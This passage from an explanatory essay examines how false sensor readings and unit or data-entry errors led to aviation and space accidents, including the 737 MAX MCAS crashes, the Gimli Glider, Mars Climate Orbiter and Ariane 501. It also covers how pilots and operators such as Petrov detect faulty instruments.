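Flight 610 took off from Jakarta at about 06:20 the next morning, 29 October, with 189 people on board. The 21-degree difference was already in the flight data at 80 knots on the runway, 17 seconds before the first officer called for the nose to come up. The stick shaker started again.

MCAS first activated about two minutes after take-off, when the flaps were fully up. It moved the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 degrees in 10 seconds. The captain trimmed back and called for the flaps to be extended, which kept MCAS off for most of the next three minutes. KNKT does not explain in its timeline why the crew then retracted them. Over the following five minutes MCAS activated 21 times, about once every 15 seconds, and the captain countered it every time. In total, MCAS trimmed nose-down for about 96 seconds and the captain trimmed nose-up for about 120. He needed longer because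 the thumb switch moves the stabiliser more slowly than MCAS did.

Meanwhile the first officer was looking for the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The captain had asked for its memory items, the steps that pilots should know by heart, about a minute after take-off. The first officer began reading the checklist more than three and a half minutes later. He also had to handle a series of heading changes from air traffic control.

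At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. The timeline contains no remark from the captain about how much trim he had been using. In the next minute, MCAS trimmed nose-down for about 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed nose-up for about 10. The stabiliser moved from 5.4 to 0.3 degrees. The first officer was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force, although certification rules allow no more than 75, and only briefly and with both hands. The aircraft hit the sea at about 06:32, killing everyone on board.

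The two flights had the same aircraft, sensor and software. One crew recovered, so recovery from this fault was possible, but two flights are too few to estimate how often other crews would recover. Even if the flights had been random trials, one recovery in two would be consistent with any recovery rate from about 1% to 99% at the 95% confidence level.

It is also hard to tell which difference between the flights mattered. The Denpasar captain knew the left sensor was new, while the cockpit recording from flight 610 contains no discussion of the earlier faults. The Denpasar crew also put the pilot with correct instruments in control early, and they had a third, off-duty pilot in the spare seat. Bloomberg reported in March 2019 that he identified the problem and told the crew to cut the power to the trim motor. The NTSB's account credits the crew and does not mention him.

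The report about the off-duty pilot is plausible, because a third person who isn't flying has time to watch the trim wheel turn. But Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 also had a third pilot, whose task was to notice what the others missed, and he did not prevent the accident.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi with 157 people on board. Shortly after lift-off, the reading from its left sensor rose to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right sensor's. A range limit like the A330's would have rejected that value. On Lion Air 610, the left sensor at one point read 18 degrees and the right −3, and the same limit would have accepted the 18. Comparing the two sensors would have caught both faults.

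By then the crew could have known about MCAS. In a November 2018 emergency directive, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had told pilots to use the cut-out switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. After the flaps came up, MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds. The captain partly corrected this, MCAS activated again, and the crew then cut off the electric trim.

The same action had saved the flight from Denpasar. But cutting off the motor only stops further movement, and the stabiliser was still too far nose-down. The pilots had to keep pulling hard on the column. They also had to turn the trim wheel by hand, but could not move it against the strong air forces, because the aircraft was flying very fast with its engines still near take-off power.

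The flight data shows two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim about 32 seconds before impact, so the motor was almost certainly back on. MCAS activated again five seconds after these inputs, and the aircraft dived. It crashed about five minutes after the sensor failed, and everyone on board died.

### The dispute over the crews and the design

Boeing's safety analysis relied on pilots to stop a false MCAS activation. The NTSB found that Boeing had assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that crews would easily recognise the stabiliser's movement, trim against it immediately and follow the runaway stabiliser procedure. Boeing therefore classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The classification determines how rigorous the protection against a failure has to be.

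Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the false sensor reading behind the movement. The test pilots therefore had only the stabiliser movement to recognise, with no stick shaker and no messages about speed and altitude. The airline crews had to identify the problem among several alarms. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of these alarms. It recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alert that can accompany a failure.

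Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. By the published timings, the captain of Lion Air 610 began to trim nose-up about 11 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabiliser, and the captain of Ethiopian 302 did so after about 12. MCAS can move the stabiliser by 0.8 degrees in three seconds, but it had finished its first full movement before either captain began to trim. Both captains may have pulled on the column sooner, which these timings do not include.

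None of this settles how well the crews performed. The NTSB stressed that its recommendations did not analyse the pilots' actions. Bellamy (2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators spread responsibility widely instead of naming one cause. Their 89 findings cover the sensor, the pilots' reporting and training, and the design and certification of MCAS.

The Ethiopian investigation was more contentious, beginning with the cause of the false reading. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB) attributed it to electrical faults present since the aircraft was built, according to AINonline's *NTSB Finds More Problems with Final Report on ET Max Crash* (2023). The NTSB concluded that the sensor's vane broke off when it hit something, most likely a bird. *U.S. safety experts dispute Ethiopia 737 MAX crash findings* reports the EAIB's objection that nobody had found a dead bird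 near the flight path. The NTSB replied that the search had been only partial and that nobody had found the sensor either. The French investigators also refer to a rupture of the vane, which fits the NTSB's explanation better. MCAS would have responded the same way to either fault, but an electrical fault from production would put more of the blame on Boeing.

The American and French agencies also thought that the EAIB had neglected the crew's performance. BEA (2023) agreed with the EAIB's conclusions about MCAS but wanted more analysis of the period before MCAS activated, when the pilots had a stick shaker and conflicting airspeeds but normal control of the aircraft. They left the power high during this period, which made the trim wheel harder to turn later. The NTSB also called the EAIB's finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, since Boeing had sent the information to all operators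 four months before the crash. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, some people involved in the investigation concluded that pilot performance had played a greater role than the design.

The three flights make that last claim hard to defend. In each, MCAS acted on a false reading, and each crew responded differently, none of them as Boeing had assumed. The crews' actions help explain why one aircraft landed and two crashed, but each emergency arose because MCAS relied on one sensor. Comparing the two sensors would have prevented all three emergencies, whoever was flying. Better training would probably have helped only some of the crews.

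### The redesign of MCAS

Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX after the Ethiopian crash. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020 with new software that changed MCAS in three ways.

MCAS now uses both angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than a threshold, which Boeing put at 5.5 degrees in 2019, the computers switch MCAS off for the rest of the flight. They can do this without identifying the faulty sensor because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. MCAS also activates only once each time the measured angle rises above the trigger level, so pilots who trim against it no longer set it off again. A limit on how far it can move the stabilizer in total ensures that pilots can always raise the nose by pulling on the column alone.

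Differences of 21 and 59 degrees between the two sensors would have switched off the new MCAS before it moved the stabilizer. The limits on how often MCAS can activate and how far it can move the stabilizer protect against errors that the comparison misses, such as a sensor that reads 4 degrees too high.

A false reading from one sensor can still set off the stick shaker and make the speed and altitude displays disagree. Canadian and European regulators therefore allowed pilots to silence a false stick shaker warning by pulling its circuit breaker. The AOA DISAGREE message now works on every aircraft.

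### Gazpromavia 9608 and sensors with the same error

Comparing sensors can still miss a common-mode fault, in which several sensors are wrong in the same way. On 12 July 2024, a Gazpromavia Sukhoi Superjet 100 crashed near Kolomna, south-east of Moscow, on a flight without passengers after maintenance, killing all three crew members. In its final report of July 2025, Russia's Interstate Aviation Committee attributed the accident to the incorrect installation of parts of the aircraft's speed and angle-of-attack protection. An unnamed source had earlier told the newspaper Izvestia that an engineer had fitted two of the four angle-of-attack sensors about five degrees out of position.

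According to the committee's preliminary report, the aircraft was cleared to climb from 5,000 feet but rose only briefly before descending. The first officer pulled the nose up to nearly 14 degrees, which disconnected the autopilot. The captain took over and stopped the descent by flying faster, until an overspeed warning went off. He then raised the nose and extended the speed brakes. At about 4,800 feet, the elevators automatically lowered the nose to prevent what the computers calculated to be an excessive angle of attack. At 3,000 feet the crew tried to pull out of the descent, but the elevators did not respond. The aircraft hit the ground at 365 knots.

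The sensor equation for feedback loops shows why such a small offset can be so dangerous. If the sensors read 5 degrees too high, for example, a protection system that limits the measured angle of attack to 15 degrees limits the true angle to 10. The wing then cannot produce the extra lift needed to pull out of a dive, even though it is far from stalling.

Before the trouble began, one of the Superjet's air data computers showed an angle of attack of 10 to 11.5 degrees and the other showed 11 to 13.5, close enough that neither looked faulty. But in level flight the angle of attack should be about the same as the angle of the nose above the horizon, which was only 5 to 6 degrees.

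## Wrong units, wrong scale and mismatched records

The Superjet's sensors were out of position, so a careful inspection of the aircraft could have found the fault. A number can also be wrong when every instrument works, if someone misunderstands what the number means. Suppose a patient weighs 70 kg. A nurse reads 154 from a scale that displays pounds and types it into a program that records weight in kilograms. The program accepts the entry because it allows weights from 30 to 250 kg, and some adults do weigh 154 kg.

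If someone multiplies a true value by a wrong factor k, the result passes a range check whenever it is still within the limits. When a weight in pounds is entered as kilograms, k is about 2.2, so a check with an upper limit of 250 kg misses the error for every patient lighter than about 114 kg, which is most patients. The same check would catch grams entered as kilograms almost every time, because k is then 1,000.

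Voting doesn't help either, because three computers that receive the same 154 hold three copies of one entry, not three separate measurements.

### The Gimli Glider

On 23 July 1983, an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel on its way from Montreal to Edmonton via Ottawa. The captain, who was also a glider pilot, landed it without engines at a disused air base in Gimli, Manitoba, and everyone got out safely. *Final Report of the Board of Inquiry* (Lockwood, 1985) describes how pilots and technicians had calculated the fuel load by hand and loaded less than half of what the flight needed.

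Canadian fuel trucks delivered fuel by the litre, but flight crews worked with its weight. Most of Air Canada's aircraft used pounds, while the new 767 used kilograms. The fuel gauges on one 767 were blank, so technicians measured the depth of fuel with sticks under the wings and looked up the volume in a table. To convert the volume to weight, they needed the weight of a litre of fuel, which is about 1.77 pounds or 0.80 kilograms. The fueller gave them 1.77, which was right for most of the fleet, but the 767 needed 0.80.

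The flight plan called for at least 22,300 kg. Lockwood reconstructed the Montreal calculation and set it beside the correct one:

| Step | Montreal calculation | Correct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel already in the tanks | 7,682 litres | 7,682 litres |
| Weight of that fuel | 13,597 "kg" (really pounds) | 6,180 kg |
| Weight still to load | 8,703 "kg" | 16,120 kg |
| Volume to load | 4,916 litres | 20,036 litres |

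The fueller rounded the result up to 5,000 litres. The aircraft therefore left with about 10,200 kg, or 46% of the minimum.

In Ottawa the crew asked for another measurement as a check. It gave 11,430 litres, which the captain multiplied by 1.78, the fueller's figure for that day. The result was a little over 20,000, about what he expected after the short flight from Montreal.

This check could not have exposed the wrong conversion factor. Let R be the required weight, L the litres already in the tanks and f the conversion factor. The crew loads R/f − L litres, which brings the total to R/f litres. Measuring that volume and multiplying it by f gives R again, whatever the value of f. The check can still reveal a misread stick or a multiplication error.

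In Montreal the captain had also checked the arithmetic with his own flight calculator and confirmed that it was correct. One technician, Rodrigue Bourbeau, was unsure of his own attempt at the calculation and gave up.

The other technician, Ouellet, suspected he had to roughly halve the result to get kilograms. He didn't know the exact figure, ran out of paper and left the calculation to the others. Nobody in the group had training in the conversion.

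Basic physics would have been enough to catch the error. Jet fuel floats on water, and a litre of water weighs one kilogram, so 7,682 litres of fuel cannot weigh 13,597 kg.

Lockwood thought it simplistic to blame a metric mix-up. The airline's rules did not allow a departure with all the gauges blank. The gauges had worked on the previous flight because a technician in Edmonton had switched off a faulty channel. Ouellet switched it back on for a test and, when the fueller arrived, forgot to switch it off again. The captain had misunderstood a conversation with the previous captain, so he expected blank gauges. Lockwood also criticised Air Canada for mixing units in its fleet and for not making anyone clearly responsible for the calculation. In his recommendations, which the FAA (2024) has republished, he called for one standard unit throughout the airline. Converting each 767 back to pounds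 would have cost US$65,000.

### Emirates 407

A typing error can do the same damage as a wrong factor. On the night of 20 March 2009, the crew of an Emirates Airbus A340 in Melbourne were preparing to fly to Dubai with 275 people on board. A laptop program calculated their take-off speeds and engine setting from the aircraft's weight. The flight management system showed 361.9 tonnes. The first officer meant to add one tonne for late changes and enter 362.9, but typed 262.9.

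An A340 can weigh 262.9 tonnes on a shorter flight with less fuel, so the number was plausible for the aircraft. Because lift varies with the square of speed, the speed needed to take off varies roughly with the square root of weight. The square root of 262.9/362.9 is 0.85, so the calculated speeds were about 15% too low.

ATSB's *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011) describes how the error passed each of the crew's checks. The captain checked the laptop's figures in a busy cockpit and missed the error. The two pilots should then have compared the weights in the laptop and the flight management system aloud, but they skipped this step, probably because of distractions. They did compare the take-off figures in the aircraft's system with those on the paper flight plan, but these agreed because both came from the laptop.

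Later the first officer read 361.9 correctly from the flight management system. When he read out the weight from the laptop, which was written on the flight plan, he said 326.9, immediately changed this to 362.9 and altered the figure on the paper. He thought he had only copied it down wrongly.

The last check used the green dot speed, which depends mainly on weight. The flight management system gave 265 knots and the laptop gave 225, although the two should have been within 2 knots of each other. Their ratio is 0.85, which is what the wrong weight would produce. The captain confirmed the green dot speed anyway, and the ATSB suggests he may have missed the difference because both numbers end in 5.

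The aircraft was too slow to lift off when the first officer raised the nose, and its tail struck the runway. The captain called for full thrust. The aircraft left the ground beyond the end of the runway, hit a light and several antennas, and later landed safely. Ballard (2021), an ATSB investigator, notes that the crew discovered the weight error only while preparing to land.

The ATSB and a French research group found that serious events involving wrong take-off figures had occurred at least once a year, across many airlines and aircraft types, so it would be unfair to blame this one on a careless crew. Crews also had no reference acceleration to judge the take-off run against.

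### Mars Climate Orbiter

Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators had months to find a unit error, and they saw signs of it early. NASA launched the spacecraft in December 1998 and lost it on 23 September 1999, as it arrived at Mars. The spacecraft controlled its orientation with spinning wheels. Sunlight on its lopsided solar array gradually built up momentum in the wheels, which the spacecraft removed by firing small thrusters. Each firing also changed its course slightly.

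NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) describes a ground program that calculated the impulse (force multiplied by time) of each thruster firing in pound-force seconds instead of the newton seconds its specification required. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software counted only about 22% of each push.

A firing that delivers 1 pound-force second, or 4.45 newton seconds, would change the spacecraft's speed by 7.1 mm per second at its launch mass of 629 kg. The navigation software would read the value as 1 newton second and calculate a change of 1.6 mm per second. The missing 5.5 mm per second would carry the spacecraft about 47 km off its predicted path in 100 days, ignoring gravity and later corrections. The firings also happened 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected.

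For the first four months the files had obvious format errors, so the navigators did not use them. Within about a week of receiving usable files in April 1999, they saw that the data underestimated the effect of the firings. But they could directly measure the spacecraft's speed only along the line between it and Earth, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that line. They raised their doubts informally and by email instead of through the project's formal anomaly procedure.

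The estimates of how close the spacecraft would come to Mars then kept falling. The navigators planned the last course correction, on 15 September, for a closest approach of 226 km. Over the following week their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km, and about an hour before arrival it was as low as 110 km. The spacecraft could survive an approach as low as 80 km, but calculations after the loss put the actual closest approach at 57 km.

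Random errors tend to push some estimates up and others down, so repeated revisions in the same direction were a reason to suspect a systematic error, even though 110 km was still above the limit. The team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the path, but had not prepared one and did not carry it out.

The navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies four days after the loss, and the unit error was discovered two days later. They could have found it much earlier, because the spacecraft's own software used the correct units and sent its calculated speed changes to Earth. The navigators learned of these data only long after launch. Dividing the spacecraft's values by those from the ground would have given about 4.45 each time, a ratio that indicates a mix-up between pounds and newtons. A full test of the ground program against its specification could have caught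 the mistake before launch.

In a statement from JPL, the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, its director Edward Stone regretted the "inability to recognize and correct this simple error".

### Ariane 501

On the first flight of Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, the software detected an unusable number, but the response to it destroyed the rocket.

Two identical guidance units measured the Ariane 5 rocket's orientation and movement. Lions (1996), in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, traces the accident to a step that converted a 64-bit number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer. The number was too large for a signed 16-bit integer, which can hold only values from −32,768 to 32,767.

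The software came from Ariane 4, where the number had stayed within the limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster. If the number had reached 10,000 on Ariane 4, less than a third of the limit, and grew in proportion to speed, it would have reached 50,000 on Ariane 5 and exceeded the limit.

Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to limit the load on the processor. They believed those three either were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The project's partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification, so nobody tested the units against it. Lions concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the problem.

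The calculation aligned the unit before launch and was not needed in flight. It kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because of an old Ariane 4 requirement, which allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped late.

When the conversion failed, the backup unit shut down, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, where switching to a second unit makes sense. But both units ran the same software on the same input, so they failed in the same way, which is called a common-mode fault. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket tilted to an angle of more than 20 degrees to the oncoming air and broke up about 39 seconds into the flight sequence.

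A validity check in the main computer could have rejected the diagnostic data but not replaced the missing guidance. Lions considered the loss inevitable once both units had stopped. He recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available data, and that designers confine an error to the task in which it occurs. In *Ariane 501* (1996), ESA accepted all the recommendations, including an end to processor shutdowns after a fault.

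### Two places called DVL

A similar shutdown halted automatic flight-plan processing in the UK 27 years later because two places shared a code. On 28 August 2023, NATS, the UK's air traffic control company, received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly that included two waypoints coded DVL. The Independent reported that one was Devils Lake in North Dakota and the other was Deauville in northern France.

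The plan was valid, but the flight would pass Devils Lake before it reached the UK and Deauville after it left, so a program that confuses the two can put the route in an impossible order. BTW Media explains that the ambiguity contributed to the software calculating an exit from UK airspace before the entry. The software treated this as a critical error and stopped processing all flight plans at 08:32.

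The backup had its own power and data connections but ran the same software. It received the same plan and stopped too. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) found that both systems shut down within 20 seconds, according to The Independent.

Controllers continued to manage aircraft safely, but staff had to process flight plans by hand, which was much slower. The on-call engineer needed 90 minutes to reach the site, About Manchester reported. About 300,000 people had their flights cancelled, and another 400,000 had delays.

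This error occurred because whoever assigned the codes allowed a duplicate and the software's designers did not plan for one. A program could have told the two waypoints apart by their coordinates, since they are on different continents. It could also have set the one plan aside for a person to examine and continued with the rest, as a clerk working with paper plans would probably have done. NATS later added filters to block similar plans and an instruction for restarting the system quickly, according to Airport Technology. It also asked the manufacturer for a permanent software change.

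### Checks on units and plausibility

Programs can store a unit with every number and use it in each calculation. Multiplying 7,682 litres by 1.77 pounds per litre then gives 13,597 pounds, and the program either converts this to kilograms or blocks its subtraction from 22,300 kg. This would have prevented the Gimli error, and it could have prevented the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter if the unit had stayed with the number from the thruster data onwards. A label added at the end is less reliable. If the ground program had printed "newton seconds" above values in pound-force seconds, the error would have remained and the file would have looked more trustworthy.

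Checking the units would not have caught the error on Emirates 407, because 262.9 tonnes was in the right unit. A limit based on that flight would have worked better than one for all A340s. If the laptop had accepted only weights within 5% of the one in the flight management system, it would have rejected anything below about 344 tonnes. But if both weights had come from the same faulty load sheet, they would have agreed, and the check would have missed the error.

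Even a rough independent estimate can expose a unit error. Someone who could guess the fuel weight only to within 30% would still notice an error by a factor of 2.2. It matters less that the estimate is precise than that it doesn't use the suspect number, but the Ottawa measurement and the comparison of take-off speeds in Melbourne both did.

### People and software as checkers

People introduced all these errors, whether when entering data, during refuelling or years earlier at the design stage. Software then passed several of them on without warning users. The Emirates laptop used one wrong digit to calculate a complete set of take-off figures that were consistent with each other, so the crew had little reason to question them.

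Some people had doubts, but these didn't lead to a correction in time. Ouellet thought the fuel figure needed halving, and the Mars navigators saw that their model was wrong. The errors remained because Ouellet couldn't name the right factor and the navigators never pressed their concerns through formal channels. People also tended to accept what they expected to see. The Emirates first officer changed a wrong number into the right one as he read it aloud, a mistake that an automatic comparison of the two weights would not make.

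Software was worse at containing a problem it had detected. In both the Ariane 501 and UK failures, one unusable result stopped the whole system, and the backup failed in the same way.

These cases cannot show how often people or software miss such errors, because investigators rarely write long reports about mistakes that someone caught. Lockwood does record that on the morning of the Gimli accident, a fueller in Edmonton correctly converted the same aircraft's fuel between kilograms and litres, as he regularly did to keep track of how much was left in his truck. The captain of the flight from Edmonton checked the load with a factor of about 0.8, which he knew from experience.

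## How human operators notice and respond to wrong instruments

The captain who left Edmonton could check his fuel load because he already knew roughly what the conversion factor should be. Operators can use the same kind of knowledge to spot a wrong instrument, and they can compare it with other instruments and with what they see, hear and feel. Most experiments on how well operators do this used pilots, because a flight simulator can produce a fault at a chosen moment and time the response.

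### Other instruments and the senses

Comparing two instruments is most useful when they work on different principles. An airliner's speed and altitude displays use air pressure. The attitude display, which shows how far the nose is up or down and how steeply the wings are banked, uses gyroscopes. The stall warning uses vanes in the airflow, and the radio altimeter uses an echo from the ground. If the attitude display shows a steep climb while the speed rises and the altitude falls, the attitude display is probably wrong, because an aircraft in a steep climb gains height and usually slows down. The speed and altitude displays are less useful for checking each other, since one blocked pressure port can corrupt both.

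Pilots also compare identical instruments. A cockpit usually has one set for each pilot and a standby set, so a crew can reject a reading that disagrees with the other two, as the captain of the Lion Air flight from Denpasar did. Like voting by computers, this method fails when ice or water affects most of the probes.

Bodily sensations are a poor guide to an aircraft's attitude. The balance organs in the inner ear respond to changes in rotation, and most people don't notice a roll slower than about 2 degrees a second. In a balanced turn, the pilot feels a force straight down through the seat, equal to normal weight divided by the cosine of the bank angle. At 30 degrees of bank, the pilot feels upright and about 15% heavier. Instructors therefore teach pilots to trust their instruments over their bodies when flying in cloud. This is good advice on almost every flight, but it also makes pilots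 slower to doubt an instrument that is wrong.

Sights and sounds from outside help more. Wind noise grows with speed, the airframe often shakes before a stall, and a visible horizon shows the bank angle directly.

### Bayes' rule and the missile warning of 1983

How far an operator should believe an alarming reading depends partly on how likely the event was beforehand. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, is simplest in terms of odds:

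odds after the reading = odds before the reading × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting that reading if the event is real, divided by the chance of getting it if it is not real. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre near Moscow that used satellites to watch for American missile launches. Shortly after midnight the computer reported one launch, followed by four more. Petrov correctly judged that the warning was false. The system had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as missiles.

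In later interviews Petrov gave several reasons. He expected a real attack to begin with far more than five missiles, and he knew the satellite system had flaws. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, radar operators also told him they had registered no missiles.

Some invented numbers show how such reasons combine. Suppose the odds of an American attack that night were 1 to 10,000, and the satellites would report a real attack 90% of the time and raise a false alarm on one night in 1,000. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.001 = 900, and the odds after the warning are 900 to 10,000, a probability of about 8%. Now suppose one real attack in 50 would begin with so few missiles, and half of all false alarms would show so few. The small number then has a likelihood ratio of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, which lowers the odds to 36 to 10,000, or about one chance in 280.

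The result depends heavily on the starting odds, and 1983 was a tense year. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) notes that Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. WGBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017) describes Kremlin hardliners as increasingly convinced that an American attack was imminent. An officer who started with 1-to-100 odds of an attack would put the probability at 90% after the warning and still at 26% after considering the small number of missiles. He might well have reported an attack on the same evidence.

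The negative radar report was probably weak evidence against an attack. Petrov made his judgement in less than five minutes, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, while a missile from the central United States needs about half an hour to reach Moscow. If the operators used ground radar in the Soviet Union, any missiles would still have been far below its horizon, and the screens would have been empty with or without an attack (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

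Petrov's former commander, Yuri Votintsev, described the incident in his memoirs, but almost everything about Petrov's reasoning comes from what Petrov said years later. His interviews differ in emphasis. He told the BBC that he only had to pick up the phone to alert the top commanders, but couldn't move. Peace Magazine, which quotes a Washington Post interview, reports that an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, and that he acted on "a funny feeling in my gut". The calculation above therefore shows how someone could have reasoned, which may not be how Petrov did. His rule about the number of missiles would have led him to dismiss a real attack that began with only five.

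### How long pilots take to respond

In *Automation in General Aviation*, Beringer and Harris (1997) tested how pilots of small aircraft respond when the autopilot or its sensors fail. In the first of their two studies, 29 pilots each flew alone for a little over an hour in a simulator of a Piper Malibu, a single-engine aircraft. The pilots believed the study was about the routine use of autopilots. Each pilot faced four faults, 13 to 15 minutes apart.

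US certification rules required that a failed autopilot not bank the aircraft beyond 60 degrees or overstress it before the pilot could reasonably respond. Certification tests usually allowed one second for the pilot to notice the fault, and the pilot then waited three seconds before acting. The three-second delay may have come from a 1960s study of airline pilots.

The most obvious fault rolled the aircraft at 6 degrees a second. Pilots took a median of 8.5 seconds to disconnect the autopilot, with a range of 1.8 to 107.1 seconds. Much of this spread arose because some pilots disconnected the autopilot first, while others tried to overpower it with the controls and disconnected it later, if at all. Pilots split the same way when the autopilot received false data from a roll or pitch sensor.

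| Fault | Speed of the movement | Mean response, immediate disconnection | Mean response, overpowering first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded roll | 6 degrees a second | 5.9 seconds | 26.3 seconds |
| Roll sensor | 1 degree a second | 11.7 seconds | 37.5 seconds |
| Pitch sensor | 0.2 degrees a second | 17.7 seconds | 46.2 seconds |

Pilots responded later to slower faults, but the aircraft moved less before they did. At the speeds in the table, it would have rolled about 35 degrees before the average immediate disconnection in the first case and about 12 degrees in the second, and pitched less than 4 degrees in the third. Three pilots never diagnosed the pitch sensor fault and flew by hand against an autopilot that was still on. Even so, only one pilot in the study exceeded 60 degrees of bank.

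The pilots' attitude display stayed correct, an advantage they would not have in a true sensor failure. In one fault in the second study, which had 24 pilots, the display drifted slowly until it showed a right bank of 25 to 30 degrees in level flight, and the autopilot banked the aircraft left to correct it. Pilots took between 12.7 and 263 seconds to recognise the general problem, with a median of 35 seconds. The aircraft's maximum bank averaged 48 degrees. It averaged only 38 degrees when a runaway motor rolled the aircraft at 12 to 15 degrees a second, because pilots reacted to that fault within about three seconds.

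On average, pilots first brought the wings level 22 seconds after the attitude display began to fail, before most of them had recognised the problem. They could see a faint horizon between two layers of cloud. In solid cloud they would probably have needed longer, because the faulty display would have been the only attitude reference in easy view.

Pilots did worst when a trim motor kept pushing the nose down. Thirteen of the 24 flew too fast or came so close to the ground in a steep descent that the researchers stopped the simulation. A warning tone for this fault made no visible difference. Half the pilots had it, including seven of the 13. In the first study, two pilots had not heard the tone, possibly because they had lost some high-frequency hearing.

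Half the pilots in the second study held an airline transport licence, but the group's median time since autopilot training was three years. Working airline captains usually have more recent practice, but they too respond much more slowly when no alarm identifies the fault. Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Test Pilot and Airline Pilot Differences in Facing Unexpected Events*, tested eight test pilots and eight airline pilots, all qualified as A320 captains, in an A320 simulator. At 5,000 feet during the climb, all the pressure probes for airspeed became blocked with no alarm. The test pilots took an average of 23.4 seconds to level the aircraft, and the airline pilots took 42.6. When an alarm announced wind shear or a jammed stabiliser, both groups responded in about 4 to 5.5 seconds, with no significant difference.

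The faults can be compared only roughly, because levelling an aircraft takes longer than pushing a throttle or pressing a trim switch. The comparison between the groups is sounder, since both had the same task. Zheng and colleagues attribute the test pilots' advantage to the practice they get with unusual conditions in their job. But the test pilots also had about 3,400 more flight hours on average, so the study can't separate the effect of special training from that of general experience.

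### Noticing a fault without understanding it

An MIT researcher and a Boeing engineer examined 31 accidents and serious incidents with unreliable airspeed and classified each by the stage at which the crew's response failed. Most crews noticed that something was wrong, but eight of those crews, about 30%, did not understand the problem.

Five of the eight lacked knowledge or training. Three of these five, for example, didn't know the limits of their autopilot. The other three of the eight settled on a wrong explanation. Two distrusted the correct speed display, and one blamed turbulence.

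All seven accidents in the sample happened when the crew had no outside view to help them, either in cloud or over water. Some crews lost control even though only one speed display had failed and another was still correct. In the two cases where every speed display went blank, the crews kept control. Two cases are too few to prove much, but a blank display gives crews no wrong reading to follow. The 30% is not a failure rate for all crews who face airspeed faults, because faults that crews handle easily seldom count as serious incidents.

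Boeing engineers doubted in 2012 that crews were reliable enough. They estimated that airspeed became unreliable about once in 10 million flight hours, while the safety target allows a catastrophe no more than once in a billion. Dividing one rate by the other gives

10⁻⁹ / 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻²

so crews may fail at most once in 100 faults. The records suggested that crews dealt well with wrong speeds during take-off, but events later in flight cast doubt on whether 99 in 100 would respond reliably.

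The engineers then reproduced many airspeed faults in simulators of different Boeing aircraft. They recorded which displays and alarms each fault affected and worked out with pilots what a crew should do. The hardest faults corrupted several speed readings at once and set off alarms that partly contradicted each other. The engineers found the weak points, mainly in understanding the problem and choosing a procedure, but did not measure how many crews would succeed.

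### Aeroperú 603

On 2 October 1996, a Boeing 757 took off from Lima for Santiago at night. Ground staff had taped over its static ports, the openings that measure outside air pressure, while cleaning the aircraft, and nobody had removed the tape. An altimeter converts this pressure into height. A speed display uses it as well:

v = √(2(pₜ − pₛ)/ρ)

Here pₜ is the pressure in a forward-facing probe, pₛ is the outside pressure at the static port, and ρ is the density of air at sea level, for which the instrument is calibrated.

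Suppose a static port seals at 10,000 feet and the aircraft descends to 9,000. The trapped pressure is now about 27 hectopascals too low, so at 200 knots the airspeed indicator shows nearly 240. A slow aircraft can therefore set off an overspeed alarm. The tape on the 757 did not seal perfectly, so the instrument errors were less regular.

The crew had overspeed and stall warnings at the same time, as well as ground proximity warnings. They asked the controller for their altitude, and he told them about 9,700 feet shortly before the aircraft hit the Pacific, killing all 70 people on board. His figure came from the aircraft's own transponder, which transmitted the false altitude. It would have matched the altimeter whether the altimeter was right or wrong, so the match was no evidence that the altimeter was right (a likelihood ratio of 1). The ground proximity warnings used the radio altimeter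 and were correct.

Nine of the 31 airspeed events also had stall and overspeed warnings together, and six of those nine aircraft left their normal flight limits. Investigators could tell which warning was correct in seven cases. The stall warning was correct in five and the overspeed warning in two. It therefore makes sense for a crew that suspects the pressure system to believe the stall warning, which depends mainly on the angle-of-attack vanes. On the Lion Air 737 MAX, however, the faulty sensor was a vane, and the stall warning was false.

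### Adam Air 574 and West Air Sweden 294

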